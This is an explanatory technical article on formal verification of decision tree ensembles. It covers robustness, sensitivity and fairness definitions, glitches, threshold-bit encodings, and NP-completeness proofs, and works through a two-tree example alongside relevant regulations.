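# Formal verification of decision tree ensembles: sensitivity, robustness certificates and counting

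## Tree ensembles in safety-critical classification

A decision tree ensemble is a machine learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which is a short series of comparisons such as "is the income below 30,000?". Random forests and gradient boosted trees are the two common kinds. Both work on tabular data, where every input is a row of named numbers (an age, a blood pressure, a closing speed), and they often outperform neural networks on it. Formally verifying an ensemble means proving, usually with the help of a computer program, that the trained model has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing checks the property only on a sample of inputs.

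Tree ensembles are suited to formal proof because their output is piecewise constant. The thresholds in the trees divide the input space into finitely many boxes, and the output is the same everywhere within a box, so a property can be proved for infinitely many inputs by checking each box. But a realistic model has an enormous number of boxes, so anyone verifying it has to weigh an exact answer against an approximate one with a guaranteed error bound, and both against the size of model the method can handle.

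### From one tree to an ensemble

A decision tree consists of internal nodes and leaves. Each internal node compares one feature (one column of the table) with a fixed threshold and sends the input down one of two branches. The input eventually reaches a leaf, which stores the number the tree outputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define a tree as a function that maps disjoint sets of inputs to single outputs. Because each comparison involves only one feature, these sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A perfectly balanced tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so one of depth 10 divides the input space into 1,024 boxes. Some trees compare combinations of features, but the mainstream libraries normally use one feature per node.

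A single tree tends to overfit, following its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Leo Breiman's random forests (2001) counter this by training each tree on a random part of the data and averaging the outputs. Jerome Friedman's gradient boosting (also 2001) trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and sums the outputs. Boosted trees are usually much shallower than those in a forest, with depths of about 2 to 10, so boosting uses many of them. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) write in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* that XGBoost, a popular boosting library, performs remarkably well with 100 trees of depth at most 5 or 6.

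How a tree ensemble was trained hardly matters for verification. A finished random forest is a sum of trees divided by their number, and a finished boosted model is a sum of trees. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* says the two "are really the same models" and differ only in training. However, Breiman's original forests pick a class by a vote among the trees, and Ahmad and colleagues, whose results cover sums, leave that variant to future work. Scikit-learn, a widely used library, averages the trees' predictions instead, so its forests are additive.

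The sum of the leaf values that an input reaches is its raw score. In binary classification a score of zero or more means the positive class and a score below zero the negative class. Libraries usually turn the raw score s into a probability with the sigmoid function,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 exactly at s = 0. Cutting the probability at 0.5 is therefore the same as looking at the sign of the score. The same goes for any other cut-off p, which corresponds to the raw score ln(p / (1 − p)). This is convenient for a verifier, since it can translate a requirement about probabilities into one about sums of leaf values and never touch an exponential. (With more than two classes, the ensemble adds up one score per class and the highest score wins.)

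### A two-tree example

Take an ensemble with two features, x and y, and two trees.

- Tree 1: if x is below 3, the output is +4 when y is below 2 and +1 otherwise. If x is 3 or more, the output is −2.
- Tree 2: if y is below 4, the output is +1 when x is below 5 and −3 otherwise. If y is 4 or more, the output is −2.

For the input x = 4, y = 1, Tree 1 outputs −2 and Tree 2 outputs +1. The raw score is −1, the predicted probability of the positive class is about 0.27, and the ensemble classifies the input as negative.

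The trees use the thresholds 3 and 5 on x and the thresholds 2 and 4 on y. Two thresholds cut a line into three bands, so the plane falls into nine boxes that no threshold cuts any further. Such a box is a region, and all inputs in it share one raw score:

| | A: x below 3 | B: x from 3 to below 5 | C: x of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| y below 2 | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| y from 2 to below 4 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
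| y of 4 or more | −1 | −4 | −4 |

These nine scores fully describe the model's behaviour. The scores 5 and 2 correspond to probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.881, and the scores −1, −4 and −5 to about 0.269, 0.018 and 0.007. Only two of the nine regions are positive. An ensemble's output can also change abruptly. At y = 1, for example, moving x from 2.99 to 3 drops the probability from 0.993 to 0.269.

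This table would be too large to print for a real model. A feature f with m_f different thresholds in the ensemble has m_f + 1 bands, and the number of regions is the product of the band counts over all features. Ten features with 20 thresholds each give 21^10 regions, or nearly 17 trillion.

### Where these models carry risk

Much of the work on verifying tree ensembles for safety comes from John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani at Linköping University in Sweden. Törnblom has also worked on avionics systems at the aerospace company Saab since 2014, according to KTH's *John Törnblom*. They say that organisations designing safety-critical systems cannot yet argue convincingly that a machine-learned component is safe to operate. One of their recurring cases is an ensemble that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It is a research model that uses data from a simulator,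 so it is evidence of the aerospace industry's concerns, not of a system already in flight.

*Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how to make a clinical tree ensemble satisfy a safety constraint by changing only its cut-off. The thesis picks the cut-off at which any further reduction in false positives would compromise safety. In the two-tree example, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25 turns the three regions with score −1 positive, so five of the nine regions raise an alarm instead of two. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is, which cannot be determined from the model.

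*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) singles out the financial sector as a heavy user of tree ensembles because they make tabular data easy to model. Credit decisions are the usual concern. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, a conference talk by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, illustrates this concern with two invented loan applicants of the same age and gender. One spends 55,000 and the other 50,000, and the model confidently gives them opposite answers. A lender would want to rule out this kind of sensitivity to a chosen feature for every applicant, including future ones.

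### What a test set leaves open

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on held-out data, the records set aside during training. This accuracy estimates how often the model errs on similar inputs, but it cannot establish that no bad input exists. In the two-tree example, suppose the model must classify every input with x below 3 as positive, and that few inputs have both x below 3 and y of 4 or more. If the test set contains none of these rare inputs, the model will appear to meet the requirement. It actually violates the requirement on them, because their score is −1, as shown in the bottom left cell of the table.

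A larger test set can still miss rare errors. If one input in 10,000 triggers a dangerous error, then 3,000 independent test inputs miss all such errors with probability (1 − 0.0001)^3000, which is about 74%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the test data, and inputs from a failing sensor or a fraudster do not. Held-out records are also poor evidence for requirements that compare two inputs, since a data set rarely contains two people who differ in only one feature.

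In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the test accuracy of tree ensembles with their robustness to small input changes. They trained the ensembles on 30,000 simulated vehicle encounters and kept 3,000 for testing. For each test input, their tool VoTE checked whether changing each feature by less than 0.05, on a scale where most features run from 0 to 1, could cause a misclassification. A boosted model with 25 trees of depth 10 classified 95.6% of the test inputs correctly, but only 34.0% of all test inputs kept the correct class under every such change. For about 1,850 encounters, the model classified the original input correctly, but a small change could produce a class that differed from the recorded label.

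A 5% shift in position and speed can turn a near miss into an actual collision, in which case the class should change. Some of the 1,850 are surely of this kind. This explains the trend across models less easily, because the test inputs and the boxes stayed the same. Random forests with 20 trees of depth 5 were 85.8% accurate and robust on 65.6% of the inputs. At depth 15, they were 93.0% accurate and robust on 34.1%. Choosing between these forests by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the much less robust one.

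Testing more points around each input is not enough either, because there can be too many possible perturbations to test. In the same study's second case, which uses 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani count 2^784 possible perturbations, or about 10^236. A proof can cover a whole box of inputs at once. For this reason, formal methods outperform point-by-point testing by several orders of magnitude when intervals can describe the noise, as Törnblom finds in *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles*.

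### What the rules require

Neither the EU AI Act nor the main standard for avionics software requires a formal proof. The avionics standard permits one, while the Act's article on robustness does not mention formal proof.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model fail. The article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. A provider could offer a proof of robustness as evidence of an appropriate level, but the wording does not rule out offering a benchmark score instead. *Robustness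 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties have not started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems inside regulated products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its recitals cite, among other reasons, delays in preparing the technical standards that should show providers how to comply. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The earlier date applies to a credit-scoring ensemble, and the later one to an ensemble that counts as high-risk because it is inside a medical device.

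Aviation has a longer history with proof. Aircraft software must follow the international standard DO-178, and for decades that meant extensive testing and expert reviews. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how the revision DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allowed certification by formal methods in the 2010s. Engineers now use these methods on conventional code, for instance to prove that a C program has no run-time errors. However, the standard doesn't require formal methods, and engineers developed these practices for handwritten software.

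The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its framework for learned components. Its concept papers on machine learning set objectives but do not prescribe the tools for meeting them. A report from EASA's research project on approving machine learning applications notes that several areas need further research before anyone can identify efficient and practicable means of compliance. In 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act's high-risk requirements with NPA 2025-07, a non-binding consultation document that proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

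So the case for proving properties of a tree ensemble depends, for now, on how useful the proof is to the people responsible for the system, which in turn depends on the verifier.

### Sound and complete verifiers, and what they cost

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified holds, and complete if it proves every property that holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that never reports "verified" is sound and one that always does is complete. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods, and DO-178C stresses it too. An incomplete verifier is still useful, but it raises false alarms that someone has to investigate.

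The two-tree example shows the difference. Suppose we want to prove that no input gets a raw score strictly between −1 and 2, so that the model never returns a borderline answer. A quick verifier might use only the extreme leaves. Tree 1 outputs between −2 and 4 and Tree 2 between −3 and 1, so the score lies between −5 and 5. This bound is correct and takes almost no time to compute, but it doesn't rule out a score of 1, for example, so the verifier returns "not proved". A slower verifier checks all nine regions, finds only the scores 5, 2, −1, −4 and −5, and proves the property. VoTE includes a technique of each type, one that bounds the output conservatively and one that enumerates the boxes exactly.

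Rice's theorem, a classical result in logic, implies that no fully automatic tool can decide correctness for every program, so the designers of a verification tool have to give up automation, generality or completeness. A tree ensemble, however, has no loops and only finitely many regions, so a verifier that lists the regions, as above, is sound, complete and fully automatic. The obstacle is running time, which computer scientists use to sort problems into complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" comes with a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. #P contains the corresponding problems of counting these pieces of evidence.

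Whether an ensemble has a bad input is a typical NP question, because a bad input can be checked by running the model on it. Proving safety means showing that no bad input exists, and nobody knows of evidence for this that is always short. Ahmad and colleagues show that sensitivity is NP-hard for ensembles, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, although it is in P for a single tree. Counting the bad regions is a #P-style problem, which is much harder in practice. Naik and colleagues observe that solvers which look for one satisfying assignment of a Boolean formula routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count all the satisfying assignments handle far fewer.

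## Choosing and stating the property

A verifier needs a precise formula, but the people responsible for a model usually start from a sentence such as "similar applicants should get similar answers". Several formulas fit that sentence, and the same model can satisfy one and violate another. In the formulas below, u and v are inputs (whole rows of the table), u_i is the value of feature i in u, s(u) is the raw score and c(u) is the class.

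### Robustness around one input and everywhere

The question behind local robustness is whether a small error in one particular record could change the decision on it. For a given input u₀ and a distance r, the formula is

for every v: if dist(u₀, v) ≤ r, then c(v) = c(u₀).

Local robustness at u₀ means that every input within distance r of u₀ has the same class as u₀, where distance is the largest change in any one feature. The two-tree example is locally robust at x = 4, y = 1 for r = 0.9, because x stays between 3.1 and 4.9, y stays between 0.1 and 1.9, and a single region contains this box. The property fails for r = 1.1, because x can drop to 2.9, where the score is 5.

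Global robustness extends the question to all records at once:

for every u and every v: if dist(u, v) ≤ r, then c(u) = c(v).

In words, the property is that no two inputs within distance r of each other have different classes. Almost every useful classifier fails it. The two-tree example fails it for any positive r, because x = 3 and a value just below 3 give different classes when y = 1. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, make the same point with university admissions. If only students above a cut-off grade get in, some students with nearly equal grades will fall on opposite sides of it.

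One remedy is to count only confident decisions. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, adopt a version that Athavale and colleagues had introduced for neural networks. The confidence of a decision is the probability of the predicted class, and κ is a threshold on it:

for every u and every v: if |u_i − v_i| ≤ t_i for every feature i, and the confidence at u is above κ, then c(u) = c(v).

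In words, no change within the tolerances t_i can overturn a decision that the model makes with confidence above κ. This property works well when the probability changes gradually, because a confident input is then some way from the boundary. In a tree ensemble, the probability can jump, so a confident input may be right next to the boundary. The two-tree example fails for κ = 0.9 however small the tolerances are, because its probability drops suddenly from 0.993 at x = 3. It passes only when κ reaches about 0.9933, its highest confidence, because no input then has confidence above κ.

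### Sensitivity and individual fairness

Sensitivity is about particular features. The question is whether a chosen set F of them can decide the outcome for anybody when everything else stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues call an ensemble F-sensitive if

there are u and v with u_i = v_i for every feature i outside F, and c(u) ≠ c(v).

In words, there are two inputs that differ only in the sensitive features and fall into different classes. In their conference talk, Ahmad and colleagues list fairness, interpretability and security as uses for this property. The use determines which features belong in F. A fairness check would include protected attributes such as gender, whereas a security check would include the features that an attacker can manipulate.

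Individual fairness is the principle that a model should treat similar individuals similarly. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use for it is

for every u and every v: if |u_i − v_i| ≤ t_i for every non-sensitive i, u_j ≠ v_j for at least one sensitive j, and the confidence at u is above κ, then c(u) = c(v).

The formula means that a person who gets a confident decision would get the same decision if their sensitive features were different and their other features were slightly different. With zero tolerances and no confidence threshold, it means that the model is not F-sensitive. Zhao and colleagues also turn the formula into a score, the share of confident inputs whose class no permitted change can flip.

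The tolerances let a verifier compare pairs of applicants whose incomes differ by a few pounds, which the strict definition ignores. But they also bring back the problem with boundaries. Suppose x is the sensitive feature in the two-tree example and y has a tolerance of 0.1. The inputs x = 1, y = 4.05 and x = 2, y = 3.96 have scores of −1 and 2, so they violate the formula if the confidence threshold is low. Moving x from 1 to 2 has no effect on the score, since no tree splits on x between those values. The change in y flips the class, but under the formula it counts as sensitivity to x.

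### Why sensitivity covers the whole input space

Local robustness compares a known input with one close to it, whereas sensitivity compares two unknown inputs. These two inputs must agree on the non-sensitive features, which can take any values, but under Ahmad and colleagues' definition they can differ by any amount on the sensitive ones.

Sensitivity involves far more cases than local robustness. In the earlier example of ten features with 20 thresholds each, a box around one input that straddles one threshold per feature touches 2^10 = 1,024 regions. Sensitivity to a single feature involves 21^9, or about 794 billion, combinations of bands for the other nine features, and each combination allows 210 pairs of bands for the sensitive one. A solver's proof has to cover all these cases, though a good solver doesn't list them individually. Naik and colleagues therefore liken sensitivity to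 global robustness, which is also much harder to verify than local robustness.

A proof that a model is not sensitive to gender covers every applicant, whereas a proof of local robustness at 3,000 test records covers only those records and inputs close to them. But the gender proof does not cover small errors in the other features, so neither proof can replace the other.

### Two published definitions of sensitivity

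F-sensitivity treats all changes of class alike. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-tree model that recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the raw score from −1.1 to 0.7, while changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. Both flip the class, but the second turns a nearly certain "yes" into a nearly certain "no" and could do more harm. They therefore add a parameter p and call the model (p, F)-sensitive if two inputs that differ only in F satisfy

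σ(s(u)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(s(v)) ≤ 0.5 − p.

The model must predict "yes" for one input and "no" for the other, both with reasonable confidence. The raw score must be at least ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)) for the first input and at most the negative of that for the second. For p = 0.15, the value used in the experiments, the bounds are about 0.62 and −0.62.

Naik and colleagues drop the change of class. Their definition compares threshold bits, the yes-or-no answers to questions such as "is x below 3?". Two inputs form a sensitive pair if

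all threshold bits of the non-sensitive features are equal, at most d threshold bits differ, and |s(u) − s(v)| > G.

In words, crossing at most d thresholds on the sensitive features moves the raw score by more than the gap G.

The two definitions differ on most pairs in the two-tree example. As before, band A is x < 3, band B is 3 ≤ x < 5, and band C is x ≥ 5.

| y | Bands of x | Raw scores | Thresholds crossed | Pair counts for p = 0.15 | Pair counts for G = 3.5, d = 1 |
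|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | A, B | 5, −1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| below 2 | B, C | −1, −5 | 1 | no | yes |
| below 2 | A, C | 5, −5 | 2 | yes | no |
| 2 to below 4 | A, B | 2, −1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 2 to below 4 | B, C | −1, −5 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 to below 4 | A, C | 2, −5 | 2 | yes | no |
| 4 or more | any two | −1, −4, −4 | 1 or 2 | no | no |

For y from 2 to below 4, moving x from B to C lowers the score from −1 to −5. The model rejects both inputs, so this is not a violation under Ahmad and colleagues' definition. It is a violation under the gap definition, and a bank that sends borderline rejections to a human reviewer might agree, because the probability falls from 0.27 to below 0.01. Moving x from A to B in the same row turns an acceptance at 0.88 into a rejection at 0.27, but this is not a violation under the gap definition because the scores differ by only 3.

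Six of the nine regions can change class when x varies freely, and the same six count at p = 0.15. Five of these six are sensitive under the gap definition. The sixth, band A with y from 2 to below 4, is not, because its partner in B is too close in score and its partner in C is two thresholds away.

### Choosing p, G and d

The parameter p must lie strictly between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, one of the probabilities would have to be 1, which the sigmoid never reaches. At 0, an input with a raw score of exactly 0 would satisfy both conditions on its own. Raising p leaves only the more confident reversals. In the two-tree example, the number of regions with a partner falls from six at p = 0.15 to four at p = 0.25 and two at p = 0.4. The first drop occurs because a score of −1 is no longer confident enough to count as a "no" at p = 0.25.

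Even a p of 0.15 is quite lenient. In the television model, the scores −1.1 and 0.7 correspond to probabilities of 0.25 and 0.67, so the flip between them still counts, although it was meant to illustrate an unsure prediction. A p of about 0.17 or more would exclude it.

The gap G can also be read as a change in the odds, because the raw score is the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 2, Naik and colleagues' usual setting, means that the odds change by a factor of more than e², or about 7.4. This moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 between scores of −1 and 1, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 between scores of 5 and 7. The same G therefore covers both reversed predictions and changes that few people would notice. Whether the small changes in probability matter depends on how the organisation uses the score.

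The parameter d limits how far the sensitive features can move. Its effect combines with that of G, as the number of sensitive regions in the two-tree example shows:

| | G = 2 | G = 3.5 | G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| d = 2 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

The parameter d counts the thresholds a change crosses, not the size of the change in the feature's units. Naik and colleagues work through a small diabetes model with thresholds of 0.005, 0.009 and 0.073 on one feature. Going from 0.005 to just above 0.009 crosses two of them, while going from 0.010 to 0.070, a change about 15 times as large, crosses none. With d = 1, the verifier would exclude the first change and treat the second as no change.

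For a categorical attribute, d should be at least the number of its thresholds, so that the verifier compares every pair of categories. A yes-or-no attribute has only one useful threshold, so d = 1 is enough. But suppose a data set codes ethnicity as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trees split between all of them. Then d = 1 compares only groups with neighbouring codes, even though the order of the codes is arbitrary. The verifier could pass a model that gives groups 0 and 4 very different scores, as long as the score changes only slightly from each code to the next.

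The meaning of d also changes with the list of thresholds. When Naik and colleagues compare several models, they pool the thresholds of all of them so that every model has the same regions. Suppose another model adds a threshold at x = 4 to the two-tree example. The scores stay exactly the same, but inputs with x from 3 to below 4 and y from 2 to below 4 are no longer sensitive for G = 3.5 and d = 1, because band C is now two thresholds away. The count goes from five of nine regions to six of twelve. (A count of regions also ignores how large each region is.)

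### Passing a bad model and failing a good one

A model that clearly discriminates can still pass a check that uses a fixed gap. If we divide every leaf value in the two-tree example by 10, all the classes stay the same and changing x can still flip the class in six regions, so plain F-sensitivity would still detect the discrimination. But the largest difference between two scores is now 1, so no region is sensitive for G = 3.5. The model also passes at p = 0.15, because its highest probability is now only 0.62.

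This can happen with real models. On two physics data sets, Higgs and Supersymmetry, Naik and colleagues found the leaf values so small that a gap of 2 gave no sensitive regions, so they lowered G to 0.05. Getting something to count is a good reason to lower G when testing a counting program, but a poor one when checking a model, because a gap of 0.05 can be a change in probability from 49.4% to 50.6%. Naik and colleagues also note that if G were close to the smallest possible difference between two outputs, practically everything would be counted. It is safer to choose G based on how the model will be used, before seeing any counts, and to check changes of class separately.

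A good model can fail a robustness check, because sometimes a small change in the input should change the class. Chandra and colleagues tested for this by looking at the training data near each robustness violation. They call a violation "anticipated" if two training records in the neighbourhood have different labels, "unanticipated" if all the records there agree, and "inconclusive" if there are too few records to compare. Across ten published models they found 5,440 violations, of which 4,335 were anticipated. The anticipated share was above 85% in six models, including two for diabetes, but zero in one of the two models for web spam. Mislabelled records may also cause some violations to be counted as anticipated, since the test assumes that the training data has no outliers.

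Monotonicity, the requirement that raising a given feature never lowers the class, has a similar weakness, because many real relationships rise and then fall. In random samples of 10,000 points per model, Chandra and colleagues found violation rates of 0.6% to 35%, and they could explain many of the violations they inspected from the data.

### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues propose a narrower property that combines the two. The question is whether the output jumps one way and straight back again as a single feature rises. A student with a grade of 8.65 might get in, for example, while students with 8.6 and 8.7 do not. A binary classifier has a glitch in feature i if

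there are u⁻, u and u⁺ that differ only in feature i, with u⁻_i < u_i < u⁺_i and u⁺_i − u⁻_i ≤ r, such that c(u⁻) = c(u⁺) and c(u) ≠ c(u⁻).

In words, an input has a different class from two nearby inputs on either side of it. For numerical outputs they replace the distance r with a steepness α. The output at u must lie above both of its neighbours' outputs or below both, and

min(|s(u) − s(u⁻)|, |s(u) − s(u⁺)|) / (u⁺_i − u⁻_i) ≥ α.

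In words, the smaller of the two jumps, divided by the distance between the outer inputs, is at least α. The magnitude of the glitch is the largest α for which this holds.

The two-tree example is sensitive to x but has no glitch, because the score never rises as x increases, and for any fixed x it moves in only one direction as y increases. Changing the −3 leaf in Tree 2 to +8 would create a glitch, since the scores for y below 2 would be 5, −1 and 6 in bands A, B and C. The smaller jump is 6 and the outer inputs are slightly more than 2 apart, so the glitch's magnitude is just under 3.

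Chandra and colleagues prove that a glitch's steepness is at most half the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. This bound doesn't help with tree ensembles, which jump at thresholds and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their more useful result is that a glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. They state that the thresholds must belong to different trees, but their proof shows only that there are two, and a single tree that tests a feature twice can produce a glitch. Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, so it is about as hard as deciding sensitivity.

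Their clearest case is a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. One feature measures dents in the outlines of the cells, and more dents usually mean a higher risk. As this feature rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the predicted probability of malignancy falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rises to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this is an anomaly. But the record is impossible, because it gives a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that solvers often find examples far from real data. The dip may still affect real patients, because −0.6 most likely falls in the same band as the smallest genuine values, and a patient with one of those values could fall in the same region.

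How common glitches are depends on the setting. In small neighbourhoods of test inputs, Chandra and colleagues found 5,440 robustness violations but only 177 glitches across ten models, and three of the models had no glitches. When they searched whole input spaces for glitches with a magnitude of at least 0.001, they found them in 98 of the 99 features of one web spam model and in all eight features of a diabetes model. But 0.001 is a very low threshold when every feature runs from 0 to 1, and this version has no separate limit on distance, so the outer inputs can be at opposite ends of the range. If a disease is more likely at both very low and very high blood pressure, a correct model of it would have a "glitch". A search for sudden reversals should therefore set a maximum distance as well as a minimum steepness.

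### Sensitivity is only one notion of fairness

Ahmad and colleagues chose the name "sensitivity" partly for this reason. Other researchers call the same property fairness or causal discrimination, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that it is only one of many competing definitions of fairness in machine learning.

The objection matters in practice because a model can pass a sensitivity check without being fair in other senses. A model that never receives a person's ethnicity is trivially insensitive to it, yet it may rely on a postcode that reveals much of the same information. Sensitivity also doesn't measure differences between groups. Zhao and colleagues cite COMPAS, a system used in US courts that has wrongly predicted a higher risk of reoffending for African American defendants than for white ones. These error rates depend on who the defendants are and what they later do, and a formula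 about pairs of inputs includes neither.

A model can fail a sensitivity check without discriminating. Age, for instance, may legitimately change a medical prediction, and the check cannot distinguish this from prejudice. Choosing the sensitive features therefore means judging which influences are acceptable, and someone has to do this before the verifier runs.

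## Reducing the ensemble to finitely many cases, and why the problem stays hard

The formulas for robustness and sensitivity range over real numbers, but a solver needs finitely many cases. For a tree ensemble, the regions can serve as these cases, and the reduction is exact because all inputs in a region have the same raw score.

### Threshold bits

To encode the regions for a solver, we collect the thresholds that the trees use for each feature, remove duplicates and sort the rest. We give each threshold a Boolean variable, called its threshold bit, which is 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The two-tree example needs four bits: x < 3, x < 5, y < 2 and y < 4.

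The input x = 4, y = 1 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1. In Tree 1 the bit for x < 3 is 0, so the output is −2. In Tree 2 the bits for y < 4 and x < 5 are both 1, so the output is +1. The raw score is −1, as before, and we no longer need to know that x was 4.

Four bits have 2^4 = 16 assignments, but not all of them describe an input. A number below 3 is also below 5, so the bit for x < 3 cannot be 1 while the bit for x < 5 is 0. Ordering constraints exclude these cases:

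x < 3 ⇒ x < 5 and y < 2 ⇒ y < 4.

| Bit for x < 3 | Bit for x < 5 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | band A, x below 3 |
| 0 | 1 | band B, x from 3 to below 5 |
| 0 | 0 | band C, x of 5 or more |
| 1 | 0 | impossible |

Three combinations remain for x and three for y, giving 3 × 3 = 9 valid assignments, one for each region. For a feature with m thresholds in ascending order, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the constraints as b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ b_m. The bits of a valid input are therefore zeros followed by ones, and the switch from zeros to ones can fall in m + 1 places, one for each band.

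A verifier that omits the ordering constraints raises false alarms. With the impossible x bits 1, 0 and the y bits 1, 1, Tree 1 outputs +4 and Tree 2 outputs −3, for a score of 1. No real input gets this score, but the verifier would report these bits as a counterexample to the property that no score lies strictly between −1 and 2, which we proved earlier by checking all nine regions.

Some data sets need further constraints. Suppose a table stores a choice among ten categories as ten yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". The ordering constraints allow all 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of these columns, although only ten can occur. Kantchelian and colleagues exclude the other 1,014 combinations with one equation, which requires exactly nine of the ten bits for "column i is below 0.5" to be 1.

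Sensitivity compares two inputs, so Ahmad and colleagues use two sets of bits, which agree on the non-sensitive features. In the two-tree example, with x as the sensitive feature, this leaves two shared bits for y and two bits for x in each input. Of the 64 assignments to these six bits, 27 are valid, because y can fall in any of three bands and so can x in each input. The model is sensitive to x if the two scores have different signs in any of the 27 cases.

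### The number of regions in a realistic model

Higgs, one of the physics data sets mentioned earlier, has 28 features, and the largest model that Naik and colleagues trained on it has 2,559 thresholds. If these are spread evenly, 11 features have 93 bands and 17 have 92, so multiplying the band counts gives

93^11 × 92^17 ≈ 10^55 regions.

A computer that checked a billion regions per second would need more than 10^38 years to check them all. Without the ordering constraints there would be far more cases, since 2,559 unconstrained bits have about 10^770 assignments.

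The number of regions is largest when the thresholds are spread evenly across the features. If one feature had 2,532 of the thresholds and the other 27 had one each, there would be about 340 billion regions. But even small models can have too many regions to list easily. The smallest Higgs model in the same experiments has 70 thresholds, which can produce up to 12^14 regions, or about 1.3 × 10^15.

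A problem can have a huge number of cases and still be easy. If every tree has depth 1, each tree tests only one feature, so we can find the highest raw score by choosing the best band for each feature separately. This is fast even with 10^55 regions. To show that sensitivity has no such shortcut, we need a reduction, which is a quick way to rewrite every instance of a known hard problem as an ensemble. A fast sensitivity verifier would then let us solve the hard problem quickly too.

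### Sensitivity to one feature is NP-complete

The known hard problem in Ahmad and colleagues' proof is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once. A small instance is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

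Given a formula with m clauses, the reduction goes as follows.

1. Add a new variable z and a new clause that contains only z. There are now m + 1 clauses.
2. Create a feature with the values 0 and 1 for each variable, and a tree for each clause. The tree tests the variables of its clause one after another. It outputs 1/(m + 1) as soon as one of them makes the clause true, and −1 if none does. Three tests are enough, so the depth is at most 3.
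3. If an input makes all the clauses true, every tree outputs 1/(m + 1) and the raw score is 1. If it makes at least one clause false, the score is at most −1 + m/(m + 1) = −1/(m + 1), which is negative. The class is therefore positive exactly when all m + 1 clauses are true.
4. If z = 0, the new clause is false and the class is negative. If z = 1, the class is positive exactly when the original formula is true. Changing z alone can therefore flip the class for some input if, and only if, the formula is satisfiable.

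In the small instance, m = 2 and the trees output 1/3 or −1. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, the score is 1 with z = 1 and −1/3 with z = 0, so changing z flips the class. For a = b = c = 1, the negated clause is false, so the score is −1/3 with z = 1 and −5/3 with z = 0, and the class stays negative.

The variable z handles formulas that every assignment satisfies. Without z, such a formula would produce an ensemble that is always positive and therefore insensitive to every feature, even though the formula is satisfiable.

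Sensitivity to a single feature is NP-hard because the reduction needs only one small tree per clause. It is also in NP, since a claimed pair of inputs is easy to check, and is therefore NP-complete.

Kantchelian and colleagues had used a similar construction to prove that a simpler problem is NP-complete, namely deciding whether an ensemble gives at least one input a positive score. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this result doesn't easily carry over to the case of a single sensitive feature, which is why their proof has the extra clause. Ahmad and colleagues' result extends to any fixed number of sensitive features, because we can add dummy features that never affect the output. It also holds when every feature is sensitive.

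The same trees show that it is NP-hard to decide whether two ensembles ever disagree. An ensemble that always outputs "negative" disagrees with the clause trees on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Anyone who simplifies a model and wants to prove that no decision has changed faces this problem.

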